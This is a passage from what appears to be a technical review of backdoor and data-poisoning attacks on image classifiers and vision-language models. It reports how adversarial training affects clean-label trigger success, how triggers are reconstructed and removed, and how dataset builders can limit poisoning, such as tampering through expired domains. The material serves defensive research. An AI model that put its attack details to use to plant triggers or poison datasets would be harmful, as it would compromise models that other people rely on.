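| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 98.8% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
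| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 79.3% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% | 55.5% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

These results are for a poisoning rate of 5%. At 1% on CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. Even with a single-pixel mark at the 5% rate, it rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

Weng and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes networks rely on features that people can perceive, and that a sticker is such a feature. The meta-review published with their paper (NeurIPS, 2020) similarly suggests that robust networks use different features and so pick up triggers consistent with the class more readily. But this can't be the whole explanation. Another of their triggers removed the blue from a small area, which they class as a non-robust feature, and adversarial training also raised its success rate on CIFAR-10, from 33.5% to 72.4%.

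Both results could occur because the trigger competes with the image content. Adversarial training removes some of the cues the network uses to recognise an airplane, so airplanes with the trigger become harder to classify and the network relies more on the trigger. The drop in clean accuracy fits this explanation, although the experiments don't test it directly.

Gao and colleagues showed that the outcome of adversarial training depends on which image changes it permits. Their CIFAR-10 results for a backdoor that adds a 3 × 3 patch to correctly labelled images include spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels instead of changing their values.

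| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Pixel changes up to 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Pixel changes up to 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
| Spatial changes, chosen to do the most damage | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Random spatial changes | 83.7% | 45.0% |

Spatial changes probably succeed because they distort the patch. Under ordinary training, the plain patch worked much better here than it did for Turner and colleagues, or for Weng and colleagues at 1%, so its success evidently varies with the details of training.

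The result reversed for a faint wave pattern over the whole image, like the one Barni and colleagues used. Spatial training didn't remove the backdoor, but training with pixel changes of up to 12/255 reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero, with a clean accuracy of about 78%.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger would need both kinds of training. When Gao and colleagues combined them, the success rate of the attack with weakened content fell from 88.6% to 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.7% to 0.04% on CIFAR-100. But clean accuracy also fell, from 94.5% to 82.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.9% to 56.7% on CIFAR-100.

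Results from mislabelled data look better but don't carry over to clean-label attacks. In an experiment by Manoj and Blum, adversarial training cut backdoor success from 100% to at most 5%. The network's training error rose with the share of corrupted data, while its test error stayed at 6% or below, so it seems to have left many of the false labels unlearned. A network trained on a clean-label set can learn every label and still learn the trigger.

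Adversarial training also gives incomplete protection against backdoors that nobody planted. Tao and colleagues searched for them in five adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They found patches that succeeded more than 70% of the time when the training was weak. When it was strongest, a patch had to be larger than their size limit to succeed. Transformations found by a different search succeeded 20% of the time on one network but 60% on another that had stronger training.

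*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) gives a theory of how adversarial training can weaken backdoors, mainly those that use false labels. In a simplified model, the training makes the output less sensitive in the directions where the poison is strongest, but also reduces efficacy. The evidence for clean-label backdoors is less consistent. When Weng and colleagues penalised sensitivity directly, the sticker's success rate fell from 17.2% to 5.7% on digits but rose from 64.1% to 75.6% on CIFAR-10.

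### Training networks to use shape or more frequencies

A preference for shape over texture wouldn't stop a network from using a corner mark, because the mark is itself a local shape. Small marks might matter less if networks relied on whole objects, as people are supposed to, but training on repainted pictures made networks prefer shape without teaching them to use the whole arrangement. Favouring the human frequency band did not make networks more resistant to adversarial changes, and adversarial training widened the band they use. None of these studies used poisoned data, so they provide little reason to treat shape training as a defence.

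Defenders could also try to stop networks from depending on a few frequencies, for example by hiding a random part of the spectrum in each training image. This should work against a checkerboard, whose variation is all at one frequency, but less well against a small patch, which is spread over nearly the whole spectrum and remains detectable when part of it is missing. Defenders would also have to check every class, since the augmentation results showed that removing one simple pattern can make another more useful.

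### Why matching human perception is costly and incomplete

A more drastic solution would be to remove every feature that people don't use. This would cost accuracy, because some of those features help to classify ordinary photographs. Suppose the features people use separate two classes by 3 standard deviations, and independent fine detail separates them by another 3. Used together, they separate the classes by

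$$\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.24$$

standard deviations. With bell-shaped variation, a threshold halfway between the classes sorts 98.3% of images correctly using both, but only 93.3% using the human features alone. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness may be at odds with accuracy*, argue that such a tension between robustness and ordinary accuracy is inherent. The size of the loss depends on the task. It would be small where the visible content already settles the answer and large where fine texture does, as in tissue scans.

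Even a network with human eyesight could learn a visible trigger, such as the hat on cats, because the labels would give it no reason to ignore the hat. To ignore it, the network would also need to know what "cat" means, or learn this from training examples such as dogs in hats labelled "dog".

### Finding and removing a trigger after training

A defender with a trained network can try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for a small pattern that makes the network assign images from other classes to that class. A class that needs an unusually small pattern may be the backdoor's target. The defender then adds the recovered pattern to correctly labelled images of every class and trains the network a little more, so that the pattern no longer predicts any class.

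When the search works, the repair can be very effective. In Weng and colleagues' tests on adversarially trained networks, it reduced the clean-label sticker's success rate from 99.9% to zero on CIFAR-10 and from 65.4% to 1.1% on ImageNet. It also worked better on their larger clean-label watermark in these networks than on the same watermark with false labels in an ordinarily trained network, where the attack still succeeded 39.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. They suggest that adversarial training helps both the attack and this kind of defence.

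Detectors that search for a small trigger pattern can miss a faint trigger that covers the whole image. Neural Cleanse, which works this way, did not flag the networks in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*. Abad, Krček and colleagues found that three such detectors recognised networks poisoned with a plain patch but missed successful *Narcissus* backdoors.

Other repairs don't need to recover the trigger. Fine-pruning removes internal units that clean images seldom activate, and neural attention distillation retrains the network with guidance from a copy fine-tuned on clean images. Gao and colleagues found that both reduced the success rate of the attack with weakened content to almost zero on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 85.5% with pruning and to 79.8% with distillation. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label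 with Positive Triggers* reports that distillation and a different pruning method lowered accuracy and attack success together, which suggests that the backdoor shared units with the ordinary task.

Defences can greatly reduce accuracy even when there is no backdoor to remove. When Abad, Krček and colleagues tested defences on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 data, average clean accuracy was 68.3% with neural attention distillation, 39.6% with a repair method called I-BAU and 12.6% with Meta-Sift, which tries to select clean training data. On the full ImageNet, Meta-Sift was the only defence that stopped dirty-label attacks and kept accuracy high. The researchers used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that tuning might have improved the results. But a dataset owner who doesn't know whether an attack has happened has no obvious way to tune the defences.

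Recovery is harder in models that connect images with text, because there is no fixed list of classes to search. *InverTune*, by Sun, Li and colleagues, presented a method for such models in February 2026. The method first finds one small change that misleads the model on many images. In a backdoored model, this change tends to push images towards the attacker's target text, which reveals the target. The method then reconstructs a small, inconspicuous trigger that produces the same match. Finally, it retrains only the internal units that respond most differently to images with and without the trigger. This lowered the success rate of an attack called BadCLIP from 98.36% to 0.49% and reduced clean accuracy by about three points.

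*Test-Time Attention Purification* checks for abnormal attention to parts of the image while the model is answering and suppresses the parts responsible, without changing the model's parameters. On four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a recent vision-language model, it reduced the success rate of three attacks from 100% to zero and usually lowered the quality score by about one point or less. It also worked when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

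Both methods worked against attackers who pair altered images with text they choose. A trigger learned from acceptable captions might produce the same shift towards one text, or the same abnormal attention, but these results don't show that it would.

### What dataset builders can do

Because the images and labels can both look right, a record of where each image came from is more useful than another label check. Han and colleagues cite evidence that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image collection, by buying expired domains that its index still pointed to. Builders can store a digital fingerprint of each file when they first collect it and reject later copies that don't match. This detects images that were replaced after collection, but not images that were altered before it.

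Builders can also limit how much of each class comes from one supplier. If ten suppliers each provide a tenth of the airplanes, no single supplier can poison more than 10% of the class. That is still enough for several of the attacks described here, so the limit alone does not stop them. It mainly helps by letting the builder train a second network without a suspect supplier's images and see whether an odd response disappears. That comparison is impossible if one supplier provides a whole class, as in the *Wicked Oddities* scenario.

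Combining checks helps only if they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each miss half of all poisoned sets, together they miss one in eight. Three filters that all look for fine detail might all miss the same trigger, such as a hat. A better combination would check the images' sources, compare the network's internal responses and search the finished network for triggers. If a check needs verified images, the builder should draw them from every class and have someone inspect each one for alterations as well as wrong labels.

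Testers should also run the finished network on altered images, since ordinary test images don't contain the trigger. They can add patches in various positions, fine stripes, coarse shading and plausible objects to photographs from every class, and record the network's wrong answers. A change that makes the network give the same answer for images of many classes is a warning sign. Clean networks also respond to some patches, so testers should compare the result with a network trained on data from other sources. They should also repeat the training, because Abad, Krček and colleagues found that attack success varied widely between identical runs for more than half of the defences they examined. These tests can reveal only triggers similar to the alterations the testers tried.
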